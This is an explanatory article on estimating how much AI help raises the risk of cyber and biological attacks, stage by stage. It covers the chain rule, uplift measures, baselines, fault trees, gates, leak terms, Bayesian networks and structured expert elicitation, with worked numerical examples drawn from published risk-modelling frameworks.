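# Estimating how much AI helps at each stage of a misuse pathway

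## Uplift, baselines and the chain of stage probabilities

Stage-by-stage estimation is a method for judging how much an AI model adds to the risk of a deliberate attack, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. The analyst lists the steps an attacker must complete, estimates the chance of success at each step with and without the model's help, and combines the estimates into a figure for the whole attack. Engineers first developed this approach for machines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and used these to calculate the overall risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace AI risk models back to that study, but they warn that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, while nobody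 has such a list for an AI system that does many things in open-ended settings.

A *pathway* is the ordered set of things an attacker must achieve to cause a given harm. A *stage* is one part of a pathway, which can succeed or fail. The *baseline* is the chance of success, or the level of risk, without the AI help under assessment, and *uplift* is the change from the baseline that this help causes. Uplift can refer to a single stage or the whole pathway, and the two numbers are usually very different.

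### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

Developers mostly measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. The large AI companies also publish safety frameworks that state how capable a model may become before the company must add safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that these thresholds measure capability, which is only the source of the risk. A score does not show who the attackers are, whom they attack or how the harm comes about.

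The same gain on a benchmark can have very different effects on the risk of misuse. Suppose a new model doubles its predecessor's score. The doubling hardly matters if the benchmark tests a step that attackers already complete nine times in ten, but it may matter a great deal if the benchmark tests the step where most attempts fail. It may change nothing if the few people who want to cause the harm lack another skill that the pathway requires and the model cannot supply.

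Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found this gap when they compared the companies' cyber risk thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerned what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerned additional expected harm at severe scale, so the same model could cross one without crossing the other. Capability thresholds do rest on some account of how harm would occur. Google, for example, derives the critical capability levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* from an analysis of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. A reader who sees only a model's score doesn't have the rest of that analysis.

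Lawmakers have made the gap more pressing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by outcomes, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, and no benchmark measures risk in those units. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call on developers to assess such risks but largely leave the method open. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and there is no consensus on what it is.

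Stage-level estimates could help connect test scores to real-world outcomes. A regulator could set a limit on expected harm, much as US aviation rules limit certain catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, and then use the estimates to work out which level of capability would exceed it. Murray and colleagues also expect stage estimates to guide testing, because an evaluator with a limited budget learns most by testing the parameter whose uncertainty most affects the result. The estimates help defenders too, because if AI help matters mainly at one stage, a safeguard that removes it there does more good than the same effort spent elsewhere.

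### The risk equation

Murray and colleagues write the risk from one attack scenario as a product of four factors:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If ten groups each try three times a year, with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt and a loss of $5 million per success, the expected loss is 10 × 3 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $3 million a year. If AI help raises the chance of success to 6.6 per cent and changes nothing else, the expected loss becomes $9.9 million. If the help also draws in two more groups and lets all twelve try four times a year, the expected loss is 12 × 4 × 0.066 × $5 million, or about $15.8 million, more than five times the baseline. An analyst who studied only the chance of success would report a 3.3-fold increase.

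Murray and colleagues treat actors and attempts separately because AI can affect them for different reasons. The prospect of easier success attracts new attackers, and automation speeds up existing ones. Anterola and colleagues combine the two into a single yearly volume of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper that applies the Murray method to cyberattacks, uses "efficacy uplift" for a higher chance of success, "volume uplift" for more attacks, and "target uplift" for the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims.

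With target uplift, an attacker uses AI to move on to better-defended victims. Such an attacker may succeed less often per attempt and still do more harm, so a falling success rate would not by itself show that risk is falling. Anterola and colleagues leave this effect out of their central calculation by holding harm per success fixed. They describe their parameter values as their own illustrative priors.

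### The chain rule

Stages enter the equation through its third factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt must pass n stages, then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is a *stage probability*, the chance that the stage succeeds given that all earlier stages have succeeded.

A hypothetical pathway has four stages with baseline probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Of 1,000 attempts, 500 pass stage 1, 100 pass stage 2, 40 pass stage 3 and 20 pass stage 4, so the probability of completing the whole pathway is 0.02. The stage 3 probability is 40 divided by the 100 attempts that reached that stage, rather than all 1,000.

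If AI help raises the four probabilities to 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, then 600 of the same 1,000 attempts pass the first stage, 240 the second, 120 the third and 66 the fourth, so the pathway probability is 0.066. The help looks modest at most stages but more than triples the attackers' successes, although more than nine in ten attempts still fail.

Anterola and colleagues point out that the product is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly, however the stages are linked, provided that each p is conditional on success at all earlier stages. Errors arise when analysts use probabilities that don't meet this condition. If an experiment on stage 3 gives every participant a flawless result from stage 2, its success rate applies to people with that starting point, and real attackers who barely complete stage 2 may do worse. AI help can also change who reaches stage 3. In the example, 240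 attempts reach it instead of 100, and the additional 140 may come from weaker attackers. Such links between stages are among the method's main sources of error, as is the choice of stages.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Analysts can state the same uplift in three ways. The *difference* is the probability with AI minus the baseline. The *ratio* is the probability with AI divided by the baseline. The *odds ratio* is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The last column below gives the highest ratio possible for each baseline.

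| | Baseline | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Stage 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2 | 2.67 | 5 |
| Stage 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stage 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.22 | 2 |
| Whole pathway | 0.02 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 3.3 | 3.46 | 50 |

Ratios fit the chain rule best because they multiply. The four stage ratios, 1.2 × 2 × 1.25 × 1.1, give a ratio of 3.3 for the whole pathway. This makes it easy to see what a safeguard at one stage would achieve. If a developer could remove the model's help at stage 2 alone, the pathway ratio would fall from 3.3 to 1.65 and the chance of success from 0.066 to 0.033. Removing the model's help at stage 4 alone would lower the chance only to 0.06.

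The other two measures, odds ratios and differences, don't combine as simply across stages. The stage odds ratios multiply to about 7.3, more than double the true odds ratio for the pathway. The differences add up to 0.45, but this sum has no useful meaning because the effect of a gain at one stage depends on how many attempts get through the others. Help at only one stage at a time would raise the pathway probability by 0.004, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.002, a total of 0.031. The actual gain with help at every stage is 0.046. The remaining 0.015 comes from the improvements compounding, so it can't be attributed to any single stage.

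A weakness of ratios is that a high baseline caps them. No probability can exceed 1, so a stage that attackers already pass 90 per cent of the time can rise by a factor of at most 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, however good the model is. Cochrane, the international network that reviews evidence on medical treatments, gives the same rule for clinical trials: when 66 per cent of the comparison group experience an event, the ratio cannot exceed 1.5. In a pathway the cap is useful because it shows that AI help at a stage with a baseline of 0.9 can raise the overall chance of success by no more than 11 per cent.

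Murray and colleagues use this to save effort. In their cyber models, they do not ask experts about uplift for any probability with a baseline above 85 per cent, so the uplift ratio they leave out is at most about 1.18. That is small for one stage, but leaving out three such stages in one pathway could miss a combined factor of up to 1.6. The shortcut is therefore safest when few stages qualify for it.

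The measure also determines which change looks largest. For example, three hypothetical improvements might raise a probability from 0.02 to 0.06, from 0.5 to 0.8, and from 0.9 to 0.99. The first has the highest ratio (3, against 1.6 and 1.1), the second has the largest difference (0.30, against 0.04 and 0.09), and the third has the highest odds ratio (11, against about 3 and 4). Norton, Miller and colleagues (2012) proved in *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* that a ranking of medical treatments by effect size can change drastically with the measure. Comparing uplift across stages or studies therefore requires the two underlying probabilities as well as the summary number.

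When help raises the chance of success, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of probabilities. Cochrane warns that readers who mistake the first for the second overestimate the effect, especially when the event happens more than about 20 per cent of the time. At stage 2 above, the odds ratio is 2.67, but the probability only doubles. For the rare event at the bottom of the table, the two ratios are nearly equal.

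The odds ratio transfers better between groups with different baselines. Suppose a trial with novices finds that AI help raises success at some task from 0.3 to 0.6, a risk ratio of 2. Applying that ratio to experts who succeed at a rate of 0.7 gives 1.4, which is impossible, and adding the difference of 0.3 would mean that the experts always succeed. The odds ratio, 3.5, gives 0.89, which is at least possible, though nothing guarantees that the experts' odds would rise in the same proportion. *The upper limits of risk ratios and recommendations for reporting risk ratios* shows that even a statistically significant risk ratio can have a confidence interval that extends past the highest value the ratio can take. No ratio exists when the baseline is zero, which is a problem for a pathway that nobody has ever completed. The analyst then has to estimate a small baseline, and the ratio depends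 heavily on that guess.

### Uplift over what?

Everything above takes the baseline as given, but analysts choose it, and their choice can affect the uplift estimate more than the model does. Suppose attackers with a new model succeed at some stage 40 per cent of the time. They would succeed 10 per cent of the time with books and journals alone, 20 per cent with an internet search engine, and 32 per cent with the previous year's AI models. The uplift ratio is 4, 2 or 1.25, each correct for its baseline.

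Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots reached the public. This wording comes from the April 2025 version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, uses two baselines in the same table. The lowest tier for weapons risk compares the model with public information or search engines, and the next tier compares it with the tools of 2021. Search engines can find more now than they could in 2021, so the two tiers measure from different starting points.

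Some thresholds name no baseline. Anterola and colleagues checked the cyber thresholds and found that Google DeepMind's specified a comparison, "without generative AI", but neither of OpenAI's did.

Experiments need a more concrete baseline, because researchers must tell the control group what it may use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, defines uplift relative to public tools alone. Its control participants had a traditional search engine. The word "traditional" matters because many search engines now place AI-written answers above their results. The study also distinguishes help in making a plan from scratch (generative uplift) from help in improving an existing plan (revisionist uplift). The baseline for revisionist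 uplift is the same person's work from the day before. No group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so the measured gain would include any improvement that came from a second day's thought alone.

Murray and colleagues set their baseline at negligible or no use of AI and rely on past incident rates to estimate it. They also say that AI is already raising cyber risk. Recent incident figures therefore include some of the uplift that the analyst wants to measure, and a baseline built on them will make the model's contribution look smaller than it is.

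The size of the baseline matters as well as its date. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti that cyber harm without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A model that raised harm by a tenth would add $50 billion a year to the estimate and under $2 billion to the reported losses. Both increases exceed the $1 billion mark, the second only narrowly, but they are yearly totals and the legal test applies to a single incident.

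The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer about to release a model wants to know what this release would change, given everything attackers can already use. OpenAI allows for this reasoning when it says that it could adjust its own requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, since that release raises the baseline risk in the world. One of its conditions is that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk. But a moving baseline can hide a large total increase. If each generation of models offers an uplift of 1.25 over the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet four generations multiply the original chance of success by about 2.4. A regulator concerned with the total has good reason to keep the baseline fixed, as the 2021 date does, and to ask for the release-by-release figure as well.

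### Help and access to help

Uplift figures are usually conditional on the attacker having the model and the model cooperating. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate how a group "with full access to this LLM" (a large language model) would fare. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds. Google defines its capability levels as those that may bring a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, OpenAI found, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each move. This finding doesn't cover how many attackers would have that access, and OpenAI treats safeguards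 separately.

Keeping the two apart takes one more probability. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker obtains the model's useful help. Then the overall chance of success is

P = a × P(with help) + (1 − a) × P(without help)

In the four-stage example, if safeguards hold *a* down to 0.25, the chance of success is 0.25 × 0.066 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 0.0315. The ratio to the 0.02 baseline drops from 3.3 to about 1.6, and at *a* = 0.1 it is 1.23. These safeguards reduce the share of attackers who benefit without making the model less capable.

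The formula treats access as all or nothing, but an attacker might get help at one stage and be refused at the next. It also assumes that attackers who get help are no different from those who do not. More skilled attackers may well be better at both getting help and using it, which would make the true figure higher than the formula's result.

Other safeguards affect other factors in the risk equation. OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users into robustness (the model refuses and is hard to jailbreak), monitoring (the company detects and stops misuse in time) and trust-based access (only vetted people get the capability). Robustness and trust-based access lower *a*. Monitoring may also lower *a*, and it can reduce the number of attempts if the company closes an account before its owner tries again.

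Anterola and colleagues account for access with a single multiplier on harm, which they call an exposure scalar. It is 1 for access through a public programming interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The multiplier has to apply only to the *added* harm, as it does in their full cyber formula. Applying a scalar of 0.1 to the entire 0.066 in the example would give 0.0066, a third of the baseline, which wrongly implies that restricting the model also reduces harm from attackers who never used it. They concede that the evidence behind their model is weakest on how much each release condition reduces exposure.

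Finally, unless the question specifies full access, some experts will lower their estimate for a stage because they expect the model to refuse. An analyst who then multiplies by *a* counts the same safeguard twice.

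## Dividing a misuse pathway into stages

The previous section used a four-stage pathway whose stages were already defined. In a real analysis, someone has to decide where each stage begins and ends, which of the attacker's activities to leave out, and how to represent an attacker who could take more than one route. Safety engineers developed the basic tools for these decisions long before anyone applied them to AI.

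### Fault trees and event trees

A *fault tree* works backwards from a harm, called the top event. The analyst asks what must happen for it to occur, then asks the same about each answer until the events at the bottom are simple enough to estimate. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate requires every event below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one. If a harm requires event A together with either B or C, the tree has two *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event: A with B, and A with C. Blocking A therefore stops the attack, but blocking B alone does not, because A and C can still cause the harm.

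An *event tree* runs forward from the first event and branches at each point into success and failure. The tree for the four-stage example has five endings: failure at any one of the four stages, or completion of the pathway. Listing the endings separately is useful when an attempt that fails late still does some damage, because multiplying the stage probabilities together ignores any harm from failed attempts.

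The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree, according to Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. Unlike a reactor component, an attacker who finds one route blocked may well try another, and defenders change their behaviour too. Murray and colleagues value trees because anyone can follow the calculation, but they concede that trees are poorly suited to feedback and to causes shared by several events.

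### Ready-made stage lists

Analysts of cyberattacks usually start from an existing list. The defence company Lockheed Martin devised one standard list, the Cyber Kill Chain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model of an attack's typical course in seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The other standard list, ATT&CK, is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit organisation MITRE bases on real incidents. It separates *tactics*, the goals an attacker pursues (such as initial access to a system), from *techniques*, the means of reaching them. When SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method, built its cyber models in 2025, it took the stages from the 14 ATT&CK tactics.

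Unlike the Kill Chain, which is a sequence, ATT&CK is a matrix, and an attack doesn't have to use every tactic in it. If an attack needs only nine of the 14 tactics and each has a probability of 0.9, the correct product is 0.39, but an analyst who multiplied all 14 would get 0.23. Analysts can therefore use ATT&CK as a list of candidate stages, but they still have to pick the ones a given attack requires.

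A shared list of stages lets two teams compare their figures for the same stage. Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent of ATT&CK exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation or for loss of control over AI systems. Analysts in those fields draw their own boundaries between stages, so two estimates of what sounds like the same stage may cover different things. Even in cybersecurity, the existing frameworks describe human attackers whose methods change fairly slowly, and they don't show how a particular AI capability makes a particular route of attack possible.

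### Choosing which attacks to model

No single list of stages fits every attack, so Murray and colleagues first choose a set of scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). They use a five-level scale of actors from the research organisation RAND, ranging from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They take targets from government lists of critical infrastructure and vectors from the seven attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues selected. They count 560 combinations, which matches the product of five actor levels, seven attack types and the 16 sectors on the US list.

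They then keep the combinations that have been common historically, add a few novel ones for variety, and drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. From the rest, they look for scenarios that cover the different ways AI could help: better attacks, more attacks, and attacks that were previously impossible. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the team refined the list with four cybersecurity experts and ended with nine scenarios.

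Murray and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing 560 combinations to nine favours familiar attacks and could miss a new kind of attacker using a new method on a new target. They argue that such cases will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, the period they model, but this argument weakens as the forecast lengthens or AI progress speeds up. Workshop participants also worried that the sum over a few scenarios is at best a lower bound on total risk, and that there is no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. A lower bound can show that risk has passed a limit, but not that a model is safe.

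### When to split a stage and when to stop

Within a scenario, Murray and colleagues work backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree, and break the chance of success into smaller and smaller parts. Narrow questions are easier for experts to answer and match the narrow skills that benchmarks test.

Splitting also has drawbacks. An expert judging whether a state-backed group would get into a system can draw on a general sense of how often such groups succeed by any route. Once the analyst divides that question into particular routes, the estimate omits any route that nobody listed. Experts may also picture different routes when they answer the separate questions, and the product of their answers then doesn't correspond to any possible attack.

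Murray and colleagues give five rules of thumb for finding the balance:

1. Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each stage and the model includes every way in which AI might help with it.
2. Avoid stages whose different outcomes would send the attacker down different paths.
3. Leave out "nice to haves", which are achievements that help the attacker but that the attack can do without.
4. Leave out stages that fail for the same reasons as earlier ones.
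5. Stop splitting when the choice of parts would add more error than it removes. This usually happens when data exist on how often the whole stage succeeds but not on how.

Invented examples show what goes wrong without the middle three rules. For the second rule, suppose that 30 per cent of attempts at stage A produce a strong result, 30 per cent produce a weak one, and the rest fail. The next stage succeeds 80 per cent of the time after a strong result and 20 per cent after a weak one, so the pathway probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.30. If AI help changes the stage A results to 50 per cent strong and 10 per cent weak, the chance of passing stage A is still 0.6, but the pathway probability rises to 0.42. A simple chain will show this uplift only if the people who estimate the next stage notice that the attackers reaching it have changed.

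The third rule is that optional work should not be counted as a required stage. For example, if a pathway has two required stages with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, its overall probability is 0.2. Half of all attackers also complete optional preparation, and their chance of passing the second stage is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the rest. The 0.4 is the average of the two, so it already includes the effect of the preparation. An analyst who adds the preparation as a third required stage multiplies by another 0.5 and gets 0.1, half the true figure. If AI help enables every attacker to complete the preparation, the chance of success rises by 100% in the faulty model, from 0.1 to 0.2, while the real chance rises by only 25%, from 0.2 to 0.25.

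Counting the same failure at two stages produces a similar distortion. Let stage A be "make something that works", with a probability of 0.5, and let stage B be a test that only faulty products fail. Everyone who reaches stage B has a working product, so its probability is 1. An expert who thinks about attackers in general may put stage B at 0.5 too, which cuts the pathway probability from 0.5 to 0.25. If AI help then raises the share of working products to 0.8, the analyst raises both stages to 0.8 and reports that AI multiplies the pathway probability by 2.56 instead of 1.6.

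The first and fifth rules are in tension, and Murray and colleagues leave the balance to judgment. Many workshop participants preferred to stop dividing the pathway early. They doubted that current data justify complex models, since extra detail can make a result look precise even when it depends heavily on poorly grounded guesses.

### Required stages, alternatives and choices

After defining the stages, the analyst has to specify how they combine. Murray and colleagues use three gates for this. The table applies each gate to the same two stage probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2.

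| Gate | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker must pass both | p₁ × p₂ | 0.06 |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.44 |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but trying one rules out the other | w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂ | 0.27 if w = 0.7 |

The AND gate is the chain rule again, so p₂ must be the chance of passing the second stage given success at the first. One formula in Murray and colleagues' paper raises each probability to the power 1 if the required event has occurred and 0 if it has not. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so a missing requirement would not lower the result. Their formula for a whole path is the plain product, which gives the right answer.

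The OR gate multiplies the chances of failure, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and subtracts the result from 1 to get 0.44. This assumes that failing on one route doesn't change the chance of failing on the other. If the second route always failed when the first did, it would add nothing and the answer would be 0.3. If both routes begin with a shared stage that the attacker has a 0.5 chance of passing, the correct result is 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22. Calculating each full route separately (0.15 and 0.10) and then combining them gives 0.235, because that lets the attacker try the shared stage twice. Murray and colleagues therefore compute shared stages once.

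Murray and colleagues introduced the CHOICE gate for cases where using both routes would expose the attacker. They describe it in words and give no formula. The weighted average in the table is the natural formula, with *w* as the share of attackers who take the first route.

The type of gate affects how much of a stage's uplift carries through to the whole pathway. When both stages are required, doubling one probability doubles the result. When either route is enough, doubling the first route from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the result from 0.44 to 0.68, a ratio of 1.55, because some of those attackers would have succeeded by the other route anyway. With a CHOICE gate, AI help can also change which route attackers prefer. If it doubles the second route from 0.2 to 0.4 and nobody switches routes, the result rises from 0.27 to 0.33. If everyone switches to the improved route, it rises to 0.4. An analyst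 who fixes *w* at its historical value will miss the uplift that comes from switching.

### The leak term

An OR gate covers only the routes that somebody thought to include. The standard remedy is a *leak* term, one more route that stands for everything missing from the model:

P = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

With a leak of 0.1, the result for the two routes above rises from 0.44 to about 0.50. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't listed every path to success, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity.

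A model without a leak underestimates the chance of success wherever an unlisted route exists, but it can overstate or understate uplift. If AI help doubles the chance of success on the first route and doesn't affect the unlisted ones, the ratio is 1.55 without a leak and about 1.44 with one, so omitting the leak overstates the uplift. If AI help mainly opens up unlisted routes, a model without a leak leaves out that uplift.

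Setting the leak to zero causes a larger relative error when success is rarer. A leak of 0.02 barely changes a probability of 0.44, but it almost doubles a pathway probability of 0.02. Catastrophic pathways have small probabilities, so zero is least safe as a default for them. The leak is hard to estimate, however, because experts have to judge the chance of something they haven't thought of. The fifth splitting rule partly avoids this problem, since a single broad question about a stage already covers the unlisted routes through it.

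### Counting cost instead of chance

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on what each stage costs the attacker rather than how likely it is to succeed. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, the researchers propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves. They chose these attacks by drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

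They then looked for *bottlenecks*, which they define as stages that take at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources. They asked ten offensive-security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 or later. For each stage, the experts gave ranges for the person-days and direct spending that a typical Google specialist would need without AI. The researchers converted the person-days to dollars using a salary of $500,000. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks. One expert assessed each of the other six, and a second expert reviewed those estimates.

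The last step measures how much AI would reduce the effort needed at the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long the AI takes on a task compared with a human, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the attacker still needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the task across many targets. In their trial, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 security puzzles. That success rate doesn't show how many days of work a partly reliable assistant would save.

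Cost, measured here in person-days, captures some gains from AI that probability misses. Suppose an attack takes 100 person-days, divided among four stages as 50, 30, 15 and 5. A skilled team always passes the first stage eventually, so its probability of passing is already 1 and AI can't raise it. But if AI cuts that stage from 50 days to 10, the whole attack takes 60 days, and the team can mount two-thirds more attacks in the same time. Murray and colleagues count this gain as more attempts per year, which doesn't show which stage produced it. They also grant that cost may offer a simpler notion of uplift.

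The 10 per cent rule works much like the cap on ratios in the previous section. If AI removed a stage that takes 9 per cent of the resources, an attacker could mount at most 1.1 times as many attacks on the same budget. Small stages can still add up, and removing three of that size would raise the limit to 1.37 times as many.

Estimating each stage's probability of success identifies stages that take little effort but usually fail. In the same example, suppose the five-day stage succeeds only one time in 20 and a failure ends the attempt. The cost method would pass over this stage because it falls below the 10 per cent line, yet AI help that raised its chance of success from 0.05 to 0.2 would quadruple the attacker's successes. If the attacker can try again, the two methods differ less, because 20 tries at five days each take 100 days, which makes this the longest stage. The methods therefore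 give different answers mainly when a failure is final, for instance because it alerts the victim. The thirteen attacks also provide little evidence about failed attempts, because all of them were famous and did serious damage.

Murray and colleagues preferred probability partly because it has one clear definition in every field, whereas cost requires the analyst to convert time, money and knowledge into a single unit. The $500,000 salary is one such conversion. A lower salary would make every labour-heavy stage cost less relative to stages that depend on buying equipment, and could move a stage across the 10 per cent line even if the attack stayed the same.

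### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

A third proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single chain with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states and arrows show which variables influence which. The method starts from a threshold, a description of a situation that society should not accept, and estimates how likely it is that the world has reached it. It breaks the threshold into variables such as the quality of AI-written content, the availability of tools and the strength of defences, which become the nodes of the network. Probability tables for the nodes define how strong each influence is.

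A network with two nodes, capability and risk, shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model's real capability is high. The chance that risk is intolerable is 40 per cent if capability is high and 5 per cent if it is low, so the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5 per cent. The model then passes a test that high-capability models pass 80 per cent of the time and low-capability ones 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of high capability rises from 30 to 63 per cent, and the chance of intolerable risk rises to about 27 per cent. Analysts can also use the network to reason from risk back to capability. If they learned, before any test, that risk was intolerable, the chance that capability was high would be 77 per cent.

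A single node can combine expert opinion and data. Jackson, Raman and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. An estimate of 0.3 treated as ten observations counts as three successes in ten. If twenty real cases then include twelve successes, the combined estimate is 15 in 30, or 0.5.

Like SaferAI, Murray and colleagues combine their stages in a Bayesian network, which in their case includes pieces of fault and event trees. But SaferAI's network follows one kind of attacker through one attack and estimates a yearly loss in dollars, while the threshold network covers a whole field of activity, includes defences as separate nodes, and estimates the probability of a state such as "high" or "intolerable". The workshop paper concludes that different questions call for different models. Two such questions are whether a threshold has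 been crossed and which safeguard would reduce harm most.

The threshold paper also argues for networks over *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws many random values for the uncertain inputs to get a distribution of results. The paper says such simulations typically need established historical data, but SaferAI runs them on experts' estimates, so scarce data don't rule the technique out. The objection that fault trees are awkward to update because of their fixed structure is stronger, though it applies less to trees inside a network.

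The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form loops, so without extensions the network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly. A node that depends on five others needs a probability for each of 32 combinations if those five have two states each, and 1,024 if they have four. An OR gate needs only one number per route, which is a practical reason to build a network out of gates even though they describe the links more crudely. The phishing network that illustrates the threshold paper gives some variables four states, and its builders acknowledge that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex network.

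Even with a complete network, somebody still has to decide what counts as "intolerable" and how high its probability may rise before a developer must act. Jackson, Raman and colleagues regard that as a decision for society rather than a statistical result. SaferAI's dollar figures also need a limit, but people who disagree about the limit can at least agree on what the figures measure.

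## Structured expert judgment about each stage

The chains and networks in the previous section need numerical estimates, but few of these can come from existing data. Attackers publish little about their work and almost nothing about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Experiments can fill some of the gaps, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which a leading state's hackers attack espionage targets with and without AI help. Trials also cover only existing models, while a developer or regulator may want to know what next year's model would change.

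Analysts therefore use *expert elicitation*, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgments. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accidents at five power plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. Experts can also estimate the final harm directly, as 46 biology and biosecurity specialists did for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, but a stage-by-stage model needs a separate judgment for each stage.

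Lorenz and Fritz (2026) explain in *Scalable Delphi* that these judgments are harder to check than ordinary forecasts. A forecast that a certain party will win an election turns out right or wrong. Here, experts estimate the rate at which a certain kind of attacker would pass a stage with a certain kind of help, under stated assumptions, and any single success or failure is compatible with a wide range of rates.

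### How a session runs

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary that shows where the group agrees and why the outliers differ. The experts then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. Delphi panels can be large. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Veeramony and colleagues (2026) consulted a panel of 272 experts on which AI risks matter most. Far fewer people can judge one stage of one kind of attack.

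Murray and colleagues use a modified version, the *IDEA protocol*, whose name stands for its four phases:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the risk model and the background data alone, then gives a first estimate with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers show the group its results and lead a discussion of the largest disagreements.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
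4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Unlike classical Delphi, IDEA does not aim for consensus. The discussion is meant to clarify ambiguous wording, share evidence and test reasoning, and experts who still disagree afterwards keep their outlying answers. SaferAI has superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting events) run the discussion and probe the experts' reasons.

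For each parameter, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a range at a fixed level of confidence, such as 90 per cent, tend to make it too narrow.

Suppose an expert's best guess for a stage probability is 0.35, and they are 70 per cent confident that the true value lies between 0.20 and 0.60. A colleague who gives the same guess and range with 95 per cent confidence is claiming to know much more. A simple way to compare them is to stretch each range in proportion to a common confidence level. At 90 per cent, the first expert's range becomes roughly 0.16 to 0.67. SaferAI instead fits a probability curve to each expert's answers.

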